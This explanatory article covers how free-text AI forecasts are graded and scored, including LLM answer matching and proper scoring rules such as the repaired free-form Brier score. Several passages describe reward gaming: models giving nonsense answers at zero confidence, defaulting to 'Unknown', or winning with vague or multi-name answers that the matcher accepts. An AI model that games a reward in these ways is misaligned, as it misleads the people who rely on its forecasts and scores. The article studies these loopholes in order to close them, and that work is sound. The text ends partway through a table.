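# Grading the free-text forecasts and judgments of AI systems fairly

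## What grading a free-text forecast involves

Researchers who test language models use "forecasting" to mean putting probabilities on events that have not happened yet, such as an election, a court ruling or the appointment of a minister. In most tests, the forecaster (the person or AI system making the prediction) gets a ready-made question and says how likely "yes" is. In a free-text forecast, the forecaster instead writes its own answer, which may be a name, a place or a sentence, usually with a probability attached. A person or, increasingly, a second language model (a model grader, or "LLM judge" in much of the literature) then has to decide whether the answer was right. Grading takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them changes the final score.

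### One forecast, from question to score

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn news articles into open-ended forecasting questions. One question is whom parliament will confirm as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Under its resolution criteria, the rules for settling the question, the source of truth is the parliament's official announcement, and the answer must be a full name exactly as given there. The reference answer, the one recorded as correct, is "Yulia Svyrydenko". Suppose a forecaster wrote "Yulia Svyrydenko, 70%" some weeks earlier.

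The forecaster first states an answer, and the usual error is not committing to one. "Probably Svyrydenko, though Shmyhal may stay on" gives two names and no probability, so a grader would have to guess what the forecaster meant. A loosely worded question can also make an answer hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues print the question behind this example in two versions, one with "by 17 July" and one with "on 17 July". If parliament had voted a day early, the same answer would have been right under the first version and arguably wrong under the second.

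The next step is resolution, the official decision on what the outcome was. This case is easy to resolve because the press service of the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine (2025), the parliament, announced on 17 July that Svyrydenko had won the post with 262 votes. But a year later the job went to someone else, as Euronews reported in *Ukrainian parliament appoints Serhii Koretskyi as prime minister* (2026), so a careless resolver who looked up the current prime minister after that date would record the wrong name.

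In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured how often such slips occur. They had a team of AI agents with web access resolve 1,499 yes/no questions, then paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of them by hand. The agents had got four of those 100 wrong. They gave the wrong answer to two, and the other two should have been annulled (removed from scoring) because the data needed to settle them had never appeared.

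The grader then compares the answer with the reference answer. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's parliament approves new prime minister, government in major reshuffle* (2025) spells the name "Yuliia", and a program that compares strings letter by letter would mark that spelling wrong. The opposite error is to accept "Yulia Tymoshenko", a different politician, because the first name matches. The usual remedy is answer matching, in which a language model checks whether two answers mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues used two different models and found that they agreed on about 97% of answers; manual checks put their accuracy at 95% or higher. An earlier paper from the same group, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), found that answer matching agrees with human graders better than multiple choice or a model grader without a reference answer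 does.

These error rates are low, but they add up. If 4% of a test's outcomes and 5% of its comparisons were wrong, independently of each other, nearly 9% of its questions would involve at least one mistake before scoring began.

The grader turns the comparison into a grade, *g*, from 0 for no credit to 1 for full credit. When the answer is a name, graders mostly give 0 or 1. But if the forecaster had written "the economy minister", the answer would have identified the right person, because Svyrydenko held that post before the vote, while breaking the rule about full names. "Somebody from the present government" would also have been true, but nearly worthless. A grader who gives either answer something between 0 and 1 is awarding partial credit, and has to decide how much. That decision can depend on something other than correctness, such as length or a confident tone, both of which model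 graders are known to reward.

Last, a formula turns the grade and the stated probability into a score. The formula can be faulty even when every earlier step is done correctly. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, sets the penalty at (1 − *c*)² when the chosen option is right and *c*² when it is wrong, where *c* is the stated confidence. An agent can therefore get a perfect score by choosing a clearly false option and stating zero confidence in it.

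### Scoring rules and honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The standard definitions are those in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Write *S*(*P*, *x*) for the reward a forecaster receives for stating the distribution *P* when *x* happens, and *S*(*P*, *Q*) for the reward it expects if it states *P* but believes *Q*. The rule is proper if

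*S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≥ *S*(*P*, *Q*) for every *P* and *Q*,

that is, if no other statement has a better expected reward than the truth about one's own belief. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *P* = *Q*, so that every other statement does worse.

For a yes/no event, let *p* be the stated probability of "yes", and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Two strictly proper rules dominate practice:

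- the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)²;
- the logarithmic score, −log *p* if the event happens and −log(1 − *p*) if it does not.

Both are written here as penalties, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, where higher is better. The literature contains both conventions, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, so a reader comparing two papers should check the sign first. The choice of sign doesn't change which forecast scores best, because the smallest expected penalty is the highest expected reward.

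The yes/no version of the Ukrainian question is whether parliament will confirm Svyrydenko by 17 July. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 70%. If it states *p*, its expected Brier penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*². The table gives the expected penalty for four values of *p* under the Brier rule, the logarithmic rule (using natural logarithms) and a rule that looks just as sensible, the absolute difference between *p* and *y*.

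| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, a forecaster who believes 70% does best to report 70%. The Brier result holds for any belief, because a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* = *q*, and the second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster cannot control. Under the distance rule, the forecaster does best to claim certainty. That rule is improper, and a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

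Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster put more than half its probability on the right side, is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. A forecaster that believes 70% has the same expected accuracy whether it reports 51%, 70% or 99%. For this reason, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check on yes/no questions but never as the main measure.

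The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on extreme forecasts. A forecaster who is certain and wrong receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier rule and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel.

Propriety guarantees only that a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes, and someone trying to win a contest may have a different goal. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance of each answer being correct. The guarantee also assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly. Paleka and colleagues show that if a known share of resolutions is wrong, a forecaster can improve its logarithmic score by keeping its probabilities away from 0 and 1.

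### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers prove right. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration can't be judged from a single question. Svyrydenko's appointment is compatible with a forecast of 70%, 60% or 20% because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, each question resolves only once. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question, while the gap on any one question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

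A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and ask of each whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred is elected, but gives no information about which one it will be. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but is more useful and scores better on both common penalties. The average Brier penalty is 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first forecaster, and the average logarithmic penalty is 0.032 against 0.056. The first forecaster lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of a forecast on few outcomes. They take the goal to be as much sharpness as calibration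 allows.

### What "fair" can mean

People who call a grading scheme unfair may have different complaints, and fixing one may not fix the others. "Unfair" has three senses below.

1. **Honest reporting pays best.** A forecaster cannot expect to gain by stating a probability, or an answer, other than the one it believes. This is propriety, extended to the words as well as the number.
2. **Equally good answers get equal grades**, whoever wrote them and however they are worded. "Yuliia" and "Yulia" should earn the same, and so should a terse answer and a polished one with the same content.
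3. **Nobody is charged for an outcome that cannot be settled.** If the official source never publishes the deciding figure, no forecaster should lose points over it.

A strictly proper rule provides the first of these only if the grades fed into it are sound. If a string-matching program had rejected "Yuliia", the Brier formula, correctly applied, would have given a forecaster a penalty of 0.49 for a correct answer at 70%.

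### Why tests kept to yes/no questions

Yes/no questions dominate AI forecasting tests largely because they are easy to grade and easy to collect. Once the outcome is known, anyone can compute the score without comparing wording or awarding partial credit. Platforms such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket write and resolve yes/no questions for their own users, so researchers can collect them afterwards in bulk. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) sampled 3,000 from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The format is also used in training. The forecasting agents in *AlphaBet* (2026) answer yes/no and multiple-choice questions and are told that a proper scoring rule will be used to grade them.

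Whoever writes a yes/no question has already done part of the forecasting. Asking whether parliament will confirm Svyrydenko, for example, gives the forecaster the name. *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (2026) objects that both closed formats confine forecasts to outcomes fixed in advance, and Chandak and colleagues argue that the most valuable foresight often concerns possibilities nobody had thought to list. They give the example of asking which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in, where a list of options would give away most of the answer.

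A system can also get yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Chandak and colleagues put the success rate of a blind guess at 50%, so training on these questions often rewards bad reasoning. Always giving the same answer can do even better: a system that only ever answered "no" would have been right on 70.6% of the questions in Bosse and colleagues' set.

Some experimental evidence suggests that skill at yes/no questions does not carry over to free-text ones, or the reverse. Chandak and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes/no questions, 20,000 free-text questions, or 10,000 of each. They tested them on free-text questions with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and an answer given with zero confidence scores 0. The model scored −0.009 before this training, 0.004 after yes/no training, 0.065 after mixed training and 0.086 after free-text training. Free-text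 training alone did not improve performance on yes/no questions from Metaculus. The experiment covers only one fairly small model, but it is evidence against using yes/no results as a stand-in for free-text forecasting.

Open questions take more work to prepare. Chandak and colleagues kept only 302 of the 1,000 candidates for their test set. They removed the 15% that a model with a search tool could not answer, and many more after checks on dates and quality. They also limited themselves to short answers because they considered it unclear how to grade long written forecasts.

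### Forecasts and judgments

All of this assumes that the outcome will eventually be known. From here on, "forecast" means a statement that events will settle, and "judgment" means an assessment that they may never settle, such as a referee's report, the mark on an essay or the rating of a job applicant. Model graders now make judgments too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists peer review, student assignments and hiring among their proposed uses, and notes that what counts as a "novel" idea or a "strong" application varies between legitimate points of view. Two competent graders can disagree about whether an idea is novel, but if they disagree about who became prime minister, at least one of them is wrong.

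Some cases fall in between. A doctor who says one treatment will help a patient more than another is making a prediction, but the patient receives only one of them, and *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* notes that nobody can test what the other would have done. The returns on an investment will come in, but too late for whoever must act on an investment memo now. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) studies model graders that rate such memos before the returns are known, and warns that using an unvalidated grader in place of the missing outcome "replaces a known noise source with an unknown bias".

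The Brier score cannot be computed without an outcome, so respondents need some other incentive to be honest. One proposal, reciprocal scoring, divides respondents into groups and pays them for agreement between the groups. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which 1,284 people worked on ten forecasting tasks under one of three schemes. Those under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those asked merely to introspect, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those under a proper scoring rule. The experimenters could measure accuracy only because the tasks had answers, so the result is weaker evidence about questions such as whether a paper is novel, where groups might agree only because they share the same taste.

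## Scoring a short answer and its stated probability

On a free-text question, the forecaster supplies the answer as well as its probability, which gives it a way to earn a good score that a yes/no question doesn't. The obvious method is to set *c* = 1 if the answer is right and *c* = 0 if it is wrong, then apply the Brier penalty (*q* − *c*)², where *q* is the stated probability that the answer is right. Under this method, a forecaster can avoid any penalty by always naming somebody impossible and stating a probability of 0%. For example, answering the question about Ukraine's prime minister with "Napoleon Bonaparte, 0%" gets a penalty of zero whatever parliament does, while a forecaster who answers "Yulia Svyrydenko, 70%", and is right to be 70% sure, expects a penalty of 0.21.

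The Brier rule is strictly proper for the event "this answer is right", and both forecasters have stated an honest probability for that event. But the forecaster chooses the event by choosing the answer, and the easiest prediction to make is that a nonsense answer will be wrong. The scoring formula in *WorldReasoner* has the same flaw. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a language model rewarded only for calibration during training may learn to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, and they think larger models are more likely to learn to do this.

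### Scoring the answer and the probability together

In work on free-text answers, *q* is usually the stated probability and *p* is the forecaster's real belief that its answer is right. The yes/no formulas above use these letters the other way around.

Chandak and colleagues derive their repair from the Brier score for questions with a fixed list of options. There the forecaster spreads its probability over the options, and the penalty is the sum, over all of them, of the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for the true option, 0 for every other). A free-text question has no list. So they ask for a single answer and treat every other possible answer as if the forecaster had given it probability 0. That leaves two cases:

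- if the answer is right, the penalty is (1 − *q*)²;
- if it is wrong, the penalty is *q*² for the wrong answer, plus 1 for the true answer, which received no probability at all.

Subtracting the penalty from 1 gives a score where higher is better: 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. The extra penalty of 1 removes the loophole, because "Napoleon, 0%" now loses a full point for missing the right answer and scores 0.

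The expected score of an answer that has probability *p* of being right is

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last form shows which answer the forecaster should give and what probability it should state. For any answer, the forecaster should state *q* = *p*, because any other number lowers its expected score. The expected score is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the forecaster should give the answer it thinks most likely. A forecaster that gives Svyrydenko a 70% chance and Denys Shmyhal a 20% chance expects to score 0.49 by naming Svyrydenko at 70%, 0.45 by naming her at 90%, 0.04 by naming Shmyhal at 20%, and 0 by naming Napoleon at 0%.

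Damani and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They give one point for a right answer and subtract the ordinary Brier penalty, so the reward is *c* − (*q* − *c*)². Setting *c* = 1 and *c* = 0 gives the two cases above.

Chandak and colleagues give examples from successive stages of training that show how large these scores are. One question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The correct answer was India. The untrained model answered South Korea at 85% and scored −0.72. A later version gave the same answer at 60% and scored −0.36. A third was also wrong, but at 30%, and scored −0.09. Another question was which official would give Harvard a week to produce records. The model went from the wrong name at 95% (−0.90) to the right one, Marco Rubio, at 70% (0.91).

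The name "Brier score" now covers at least three quantities, which are easy to confuse. Damani and colleagues train on the repaired reward but report the plain penalty (*q* − *c*)², where lower is better. A model that gave only wrong answers, each with a stated probability of 0%, would get a perfect penalty of 0, so the penalty has to be read together with accuracy. Chandak and colleagues report the repaired score, which runs from −1 to 1, but the prompt they give their model uses the version before the shift, which runs from −2 to 0. The shift adds 1 to every score and doesn't change the incentives.

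The derivation assumes that a forecaster who gives Svyrydenko 70% gives everyone else 0%, which Chandak and colleagues acknowledge is false. The score therefore ignores how the forecaster distributes the other 30%, so a shrewd second choice gets no credit.

### Why the same repair fails with the logarithmic rule

The logarithmic rule looks like an equally good candidate, being strictly proper too. Give one point for a right answer and subtract the logarithmic penalty, and the reward is 1 + log *q* if the answer is right and log(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. The forecaster still does best to state *q* = *p*. But its expected reward is then

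*p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) = *p* − *H*(*p*),

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the event, a measure of how uncertain it is. With natural logarithms this is negative for every *p* below about 0.65. Nonsense at 0% earns 0, so a forecaster who is 60% sure of the right answer does better by naming Napoleon.

The table gives an honest forecaster's expected reward under the plain Brier penalty and under the two repairs. The Brier penalty's sign is reversed so that higher is better throughout. A nonsense answer with a stated probability of 0% earns 0 in every column.

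| Probability that the answer is right | Plain Brier | One point plus Brier | One point plus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition that explains the pattern. Let a right answer earn λ points, and let *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) be the penalties for stating *p* when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The forecaster always prefers the likelier of two answers if and only if

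*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p* between 0 and 1.

Switching to a slightly more likely answer turns a few wrong outcomes into right ones. Each of these gains λ points and receives the penalty for being right instead of the penalty for being wrong. If the first penalty ever exceeds the second by more than λ, the forecaster scores better with a less likely answer over some range of *p*.

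For the Brier rule the difference is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so one point is just enough. With half a point, nonsense would beat honest answers whose probability is below 50%. For the logarithmic rule the difference is log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. With λ = 1 the condition fails below about 27%, and a forecaster choosing between two sincere guesses in that range gets a higher expected score by giving the *less* likely one. A larger prize reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At five points for a right answer, nonsense beats sincere guesses only below about 2%, but on many free-text questions even the best guess is that unlikely to be right.

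Treating the answer as a forecast over a list of options also fails. If the forecaster names one answer and the rule assigns probability 0 to all the others, then whenever the named answer is wrong, the correct one has probability 0 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

### Deciding whether the answer is right

All these formulas assume *c* is known. Comparing strings can't determine it reliably, even with added rules for common variants. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that such rules reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones.

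*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* uses roughly the following procedure for answer matching, where the "matcher" is the language model that compares the answers.

1. The forecaster puts its final answer between markers, and a program extracts that and discards the reasoning.
2. The program sends the matcher the question, the reference answer and the forecaster's answer.
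3. The matcher's instructions are to decide whether the answer contains at least as much information as the reference, in whatever words. A number must be within 1% of the reference. The matcher is told not to assess whether the answer is true.
4. The matcher reasons step by step and ends with a 1 for a match or a 0 for none, which becomes *c*.

The third step makes grading easy because a matcher only has to recognise a paraphrase of the reference answer, whereas a model grading without one has to know the solution itself. On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, the paper checked graders against a program that compares mathematical expressions. It measured agreement using Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with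 it. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

No program can check answers in ordinary language, so for two sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two of the paper's authors graded about 800 responses each by hand. The better matchers, which compare a response with a reference answer, agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. When frontier models judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

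Those results come from a favourable selection of exam questions. The annotators kept only questions that had a single right answer and were specific enough to answer without the options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. For forecasts, the evidence comes from Chandak and colleagues, who found 97% agreement between matchers and at least 95% accuracy. The accuracy figure comes from a manual check of their model's answers, before and after training, to 207 questions drawn from *The Guardian*. The agreement figure is weaker evidence, since both matchers may make the same mistake. The 95% figure is also less impressive when most answers are wrong. Their trained model got 33% of its test questions right, so a matcher that rejected every answer would have been correct on 67% of them.

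Still, 95% is good enough for many purposes. How much a matching error affects the score depends on the answer's stated probability, *q*. A right answer scores (2*q* − *q*²) − (−*q*²) = 2*q* more than a wrong one, so a single mistaken match shifts the score by twice the stated probability. On a scale from −1 to 1, that is a shift of 0.1 for an answer given at 5% and 1.8 for one given at 90%. Graders who have measured how often these errors happen can correct for them in averages over many questions.

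Chandak and colleagues also guarded against a model learning the quirks of its own matcher. They used Qwen3-4B, which is cheap and fast to run, to assign rewards during training, and a different model, Llama-4-Scout, to grade the final test.

### Answers coarser or finer than the reference

A matcher also needs a rule for true answers that are more or less specific than the reference. The prompt in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice* accepts more specific answers but rejects less specific ones. For example, "Labrador" matches the reference "dog" because it includes all the information in the reference, but "dog" does not match the reference "Labrador". The human annotators followed the same rule.

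Coarse answers need strict grading because an honest forecaster expects *p*² under the repaired score, and a vaguer answer always has a higher *p*. Suppose a matcher accepted "a member of the present government" as a match for Svyrydenko, and a forecaster thought this 95% likely. The forecaster would expect 0.90 instead of the 0.49 it gets for her name. Because the formula gives the likeliest answer the highest expected score, the vaguest answer would win, and no adjustment to the probability term would help. The score rewards foresight only if the question sets how specific an answer must be. The accepted formats in Chandak and colleagues' questions, such as a full name, do this.

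Accepting answers that are more specific than the reference is harder to defend in forecasting. The matcher checks an answer only against the reference, so it does not penalize added details that are false. "Svyrydenko, with 300 votes" would pass because it gives the reference answer, though she received 262. The forecaster gains nothing by adding the vote count, but a reader who sees the answer marked right may believe all of it.

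A more serious problem is that the prompt allows a response to contain additional possible answers. Read literally, it accepts "Svyrydenko or Shmyhal", which includes the reference answer and is more likely to be right than either name alone. The paper says it did not test matchers against vague or multiple answers intended to fool them. A forecasting test can prevent this by rejecting any response that names more than one candidate. The free-form Brier score already assumes one candidate per response.

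Some coarse answers, such as "the economy minister", deserve partial credit. Graders could give it by using grades between 0 and 1, though this changes what an honest forecaster should say.

### What happens when models train on the score

A proof that honesty earns the highest expected reward doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to be honest. Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They compared training on the combined reward with training on a reward for correctness alone.

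On HotpotQA, accuracy was nearly the same when training rewarded correctness alone (63.0%) as with the combined reward (62.1%), but calibration was much better with the combined reward. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. It was 0.37 with correctness alone and 0.03 with the combined reward. On six other datasets the difference was smaller, with errors of 0.46 for correctness alone and 0.21 for the combined reward, and 0.21 is still large. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

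HotpotQA asks about facts. Chandak and colleagues ran the comparison on forecasts, training Qwen3-8B on their full set of about 52,000 questions with three rewards:

- accuracy alone, *c*;
- the free-form Brier score alone, which is Damani and colleagues' combined reward under another name;
- accuracy plus the free-form Brier score, which in effect gives two points for a right answer instead of one.

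When the reward was accuracy alone, the model's free-form Brier score on the validation questions was negative, worse than if it had given every answer a probability of 0%. When the reward was the Brier score alone, calibration and accuracy both improved, but accuracy improved less than it might have. The third reward gave the highest accuracy and a Brier score as good as the second's.

The model trained on the Brier score alone answered "Unknown", with a probability near 0, in about 40% of samples. The model trained with the added accuracy term did so in about 4%.

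This resembles the nonsense-answer problem, except that under the repaired score a sincere guess always beats "Unknown" in expectation. At low probabilities, though, the advantage is tiny. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.0025. The blog post *OpenForecaster*, from the same team, suggests that this is the likely explanation, because being right hardly changes the reward when the model gives a low probability, so training gives it little reason to explore. With the accuracy term, the same guess has an expected score of 0.0525, about twenty times as much. The model still has an incentive to state its probability honestly, because the added term does not depend on *q*, and Damani and colleagues' condition holds for two points if it holds for one. The same explanation would account for why their model kept its accuracy on HotpotQA with the single-point reward,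 since it was right more than half the time and a typical guess was worth far more.

The team trained its final model, OpenForecaster 8B, with the third reward, together with 2,000 yes/no questions scored by the ordinary Brier rule. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, it had a better free-form Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. Sarfati and colleagues sampled 29,600 answers from Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a different forecaster trained on the same questions, and found it overconfident at every sampling temperature they tried. They describe its training only as reinforcement learning from verifiable outcomes, so their result is not a direct test of the free-form Brier score.

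### Whether the choice of proper rule matters

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strictly proper rules, which all reward honesty, also produce the same forecaster. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on 7,076 yes/no questions, changing only the rule. They used the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules and two from the "beta" family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors count most.

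Training with different rules can produce different results because the rules differ in how much worse they score one dishonest forecast than another. When an event happens, the difference in Brier penalty between forecasts of 2% and 10% is about twice the difference between 46% and 54%. Under the logarithmic rule, it is ten times as large. The training method samples eight forecasts per question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the logarithmic rule pushes a model away from rash forecasts near 0 much more strongly.

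On 965 held-out questions, all five trained models beat the untrained one, which had a Brier penalty of 0.186. The Brier-trained model had the lowest penalty, 0.1648. The log-trained model came next at 0.1653 and was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.043 against 0.057. The model trained with the rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% did worst of the five, at 0.173. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, however. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic conditions with three random seeds, the order reversed, with penalties of 0.1662 for Brier and 0.1651 for logarithmic, so the difference is too small to be a reason for choosing either rule.

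A difference in the kind of error held up better. The team used a statistical model that divides a forecaster's advantage into less bias (systematic over- or underestimation), more information (forecasts that follow the outcomes) and less noise (scatter unrelated to the outcomes). The Brier-trained models gained more from information and the log-trained models more from reduced noise, and this contrast appeared again in the three-seed repeat. If the contrast is real, the logarithmic rule might suit a user who acts on single forecasts, and the Brier rule might suit one who averages several, since averaging cancels much of the noise.

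All of this concerns yes/no questions, where the forecaster cannot change the subject or give a nonsense answer. Free text allows both, which is enough to rule out the simple logarithmic reward regardless of these subtler differences.

### Scoring several guesses

Asking for one answer wastes what the forecaster knows about the others. Chandak and colleagues note that the Brier score for lists of options would still apply if the forecaster reported all its guesses, and leave this for future work. The algebra is simple. Let the forecaster give different answers with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. With the same shift as before, the score is

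2*q*\* − (*q*₁² + *q*₂² + …),

where *q*\* is the probability on the guess that proves right, or 0 if none does. If the true probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the honest forecaster expects *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, so each further sincere guess adds a little and none costs anything in expectation.

Suppose a forecaster writes "Svyrydenko 70%, Shmyhal 20%". If Svyrydenko wins, the forecast scores 0.87, slightly less than the 0.91 it would get for "Svyrydenko 70%" alone. Adding the second name raises the score from −0.49 to −0.13 if Shmyhal wins, and lowers it from −0.49 to −0.53 if somebody else does. If the forecaster believes the stated probabilities, adding Shmyhal raises the expected score from 0.49 to 0.53. The leftover 10% must get no credit, because if "somebody else" counted as a guess that could be right, "somebody else, 100%" would create the same problem as the nonsense answer.

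The formula assumes that at most one guess can be right. A forecaster who lists "Yulia Svyrydenko, 70%" and "Yuliia Svyrydenko, 70%" and gets credit for both scores 1.82, while a single correct answer given at 100% scores 1. The grader therefore has to compare the guesses with each other as well as with the reference, merge those that mean the same thing, and reject lists in which one guess includes another, such as "Svyrydenko" and "a member of the present government".

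Models may also struggle to keep the probabilities in a list from totalling more than 1 when only one answer can be right. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question, averaged the confidence attached to each distinct answer and added up the averages. For the model trained on their combined reward, the totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but rose above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though less than for the model trained on correctness alone. The model generated each answer separately, without access to the others. A model that writes all its guesses in one list can at least check that their probabilities total no more than 1.

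## How partial credit changes what a forecaster should say

Suppose a question asks who will be a country's next prime minister, and a forecaster names a party instead of a person. If that party's candidate gets the job, the answer is not clearly right or wrong. A grader can give partial credit by replacing *c*, which is 0 or 1, with a grade *g* that can also fall in between. The score can still be calculated the same way, but the stated probability no longer means what it did, and the forecaster may score better by giving a different answer.

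### The stated number becomes an expected grade

Both cases of the free-form Brier score fit into one formula, 2*qc* − *q*², so the version with grades is

2*qg* − *q*².

Let *m* = E[*g*] be the grade the forecaster expects for its answer, averaged over everything it thinks might happen. Its expected score is then

2*qm* − *q*² = *m*² − (*q* − *m*)²,

which is highest at *q* = *m*. This is an instance of a general fact that Waghmare and Ziegel mention in passing: squared error is the loss to minimise when estimating an expectation.

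If every grade is 0 or 1, the expected grade is the probability of being right. With partial credit, the two can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the ruling party will keep the premiership, and the grader gives half credit for naming the right party. The best number to state is the expected grade, 45%, but a reader who sees "the ruling party, 45%" will think the party is a slight underdog. A calibration chart will also mislead unless it plots the average grade, because about 90 of 100 such answers will be true but their average grade will be 0.45.

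The instructions to the forecaster have to change too. Chandak and colleagues prompt the model to state how likely its answer is to be correct, which suits their all-or-nothing grades. If a test with partial credit kept that wording, a forecaster that followed it would state 90% and have an expected score of 0, while one that ignored it and stated 45% would have an expected score of 0.2025.

Partial credit also makes the forecaster's number less informative. "50%" can mean an even chance of getting full credit or none, or it can mean that half credit is certain.

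### When the vague answer wins

The expected score at the best *q* is *m*², so the forecaster should give whichever answer has the highest expected grade. Suppose it gives the favourite in the ruling party's leadership contest a 40% chance of becoming prime minister, and a wrong name gets a grade of 0. Naming the favourite has an expected grade of 0.40 and an expected score of 0.16. Naming only the party has an expected grade of 0.45 and an expected score of 0.2025. The forecaster therefore does better by naming only the party, even though the question asked for a person.

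The general condition is simple. If the party answer earns a credit of *s*, naming the person is better only when

P(person) / P(party) > *s*.

Because the candidate belongs to the party, the left side is the probability that the candidate gets the job *given* that the party keeps it, here 0.40/0.90, or about 44%. With half credit for the party, naming a candidate therefore improves a forecaster's expected score only if this probability is above 50%. Whoever wrote the rubric probably didn't mean to set that threshold.

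There is a worse version. Damani and colleagues write the same score as *c* − (*q* − *c*)², which equals 2*qc* − *q*² only because *c*² = *c* when *c* is 0 or 1. For grades in between, the two formulas differ:

*g* − (*q* − *g*)² = 2*qg* − *q*² + *g*(1 − *g*).

The best number to state is still *m*, but the expected score is now *m*² + E[*g*(1 − *g*)]. The added term is zero for a grade of 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, for a grade of one half, so answers that reliably earn half credit gain the most. The party answer now has an expected score of 0.4275. The name's expected score is still 0.16, and it would need more than a 65% chance of being right to match the party answer. An answer certain to earn half credit scores 0.5, the same as the expected score of a name with a 71% chance of being right.

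A developer who wants to add partial credit to an existing training reward may well just replace the correctness flag with a grade. Whether the result is tolerable or disastrous depends on which of two formulas the code uses, although the two are identical until the flag is replaced.

### Testing the remedies

The table gives the expected score of each answer when the forecaster states the best number for it. Every row except the second uses 2*qg* − *q*².

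| Grading scheme | Names the favourite | Names only the party |
|---|---|---|
| Half credit for the party | 0.16 | 0.2025 |
| Half credit for the party, with *g* − (*q* − *g*)² | 0.16 | 0.4275 |
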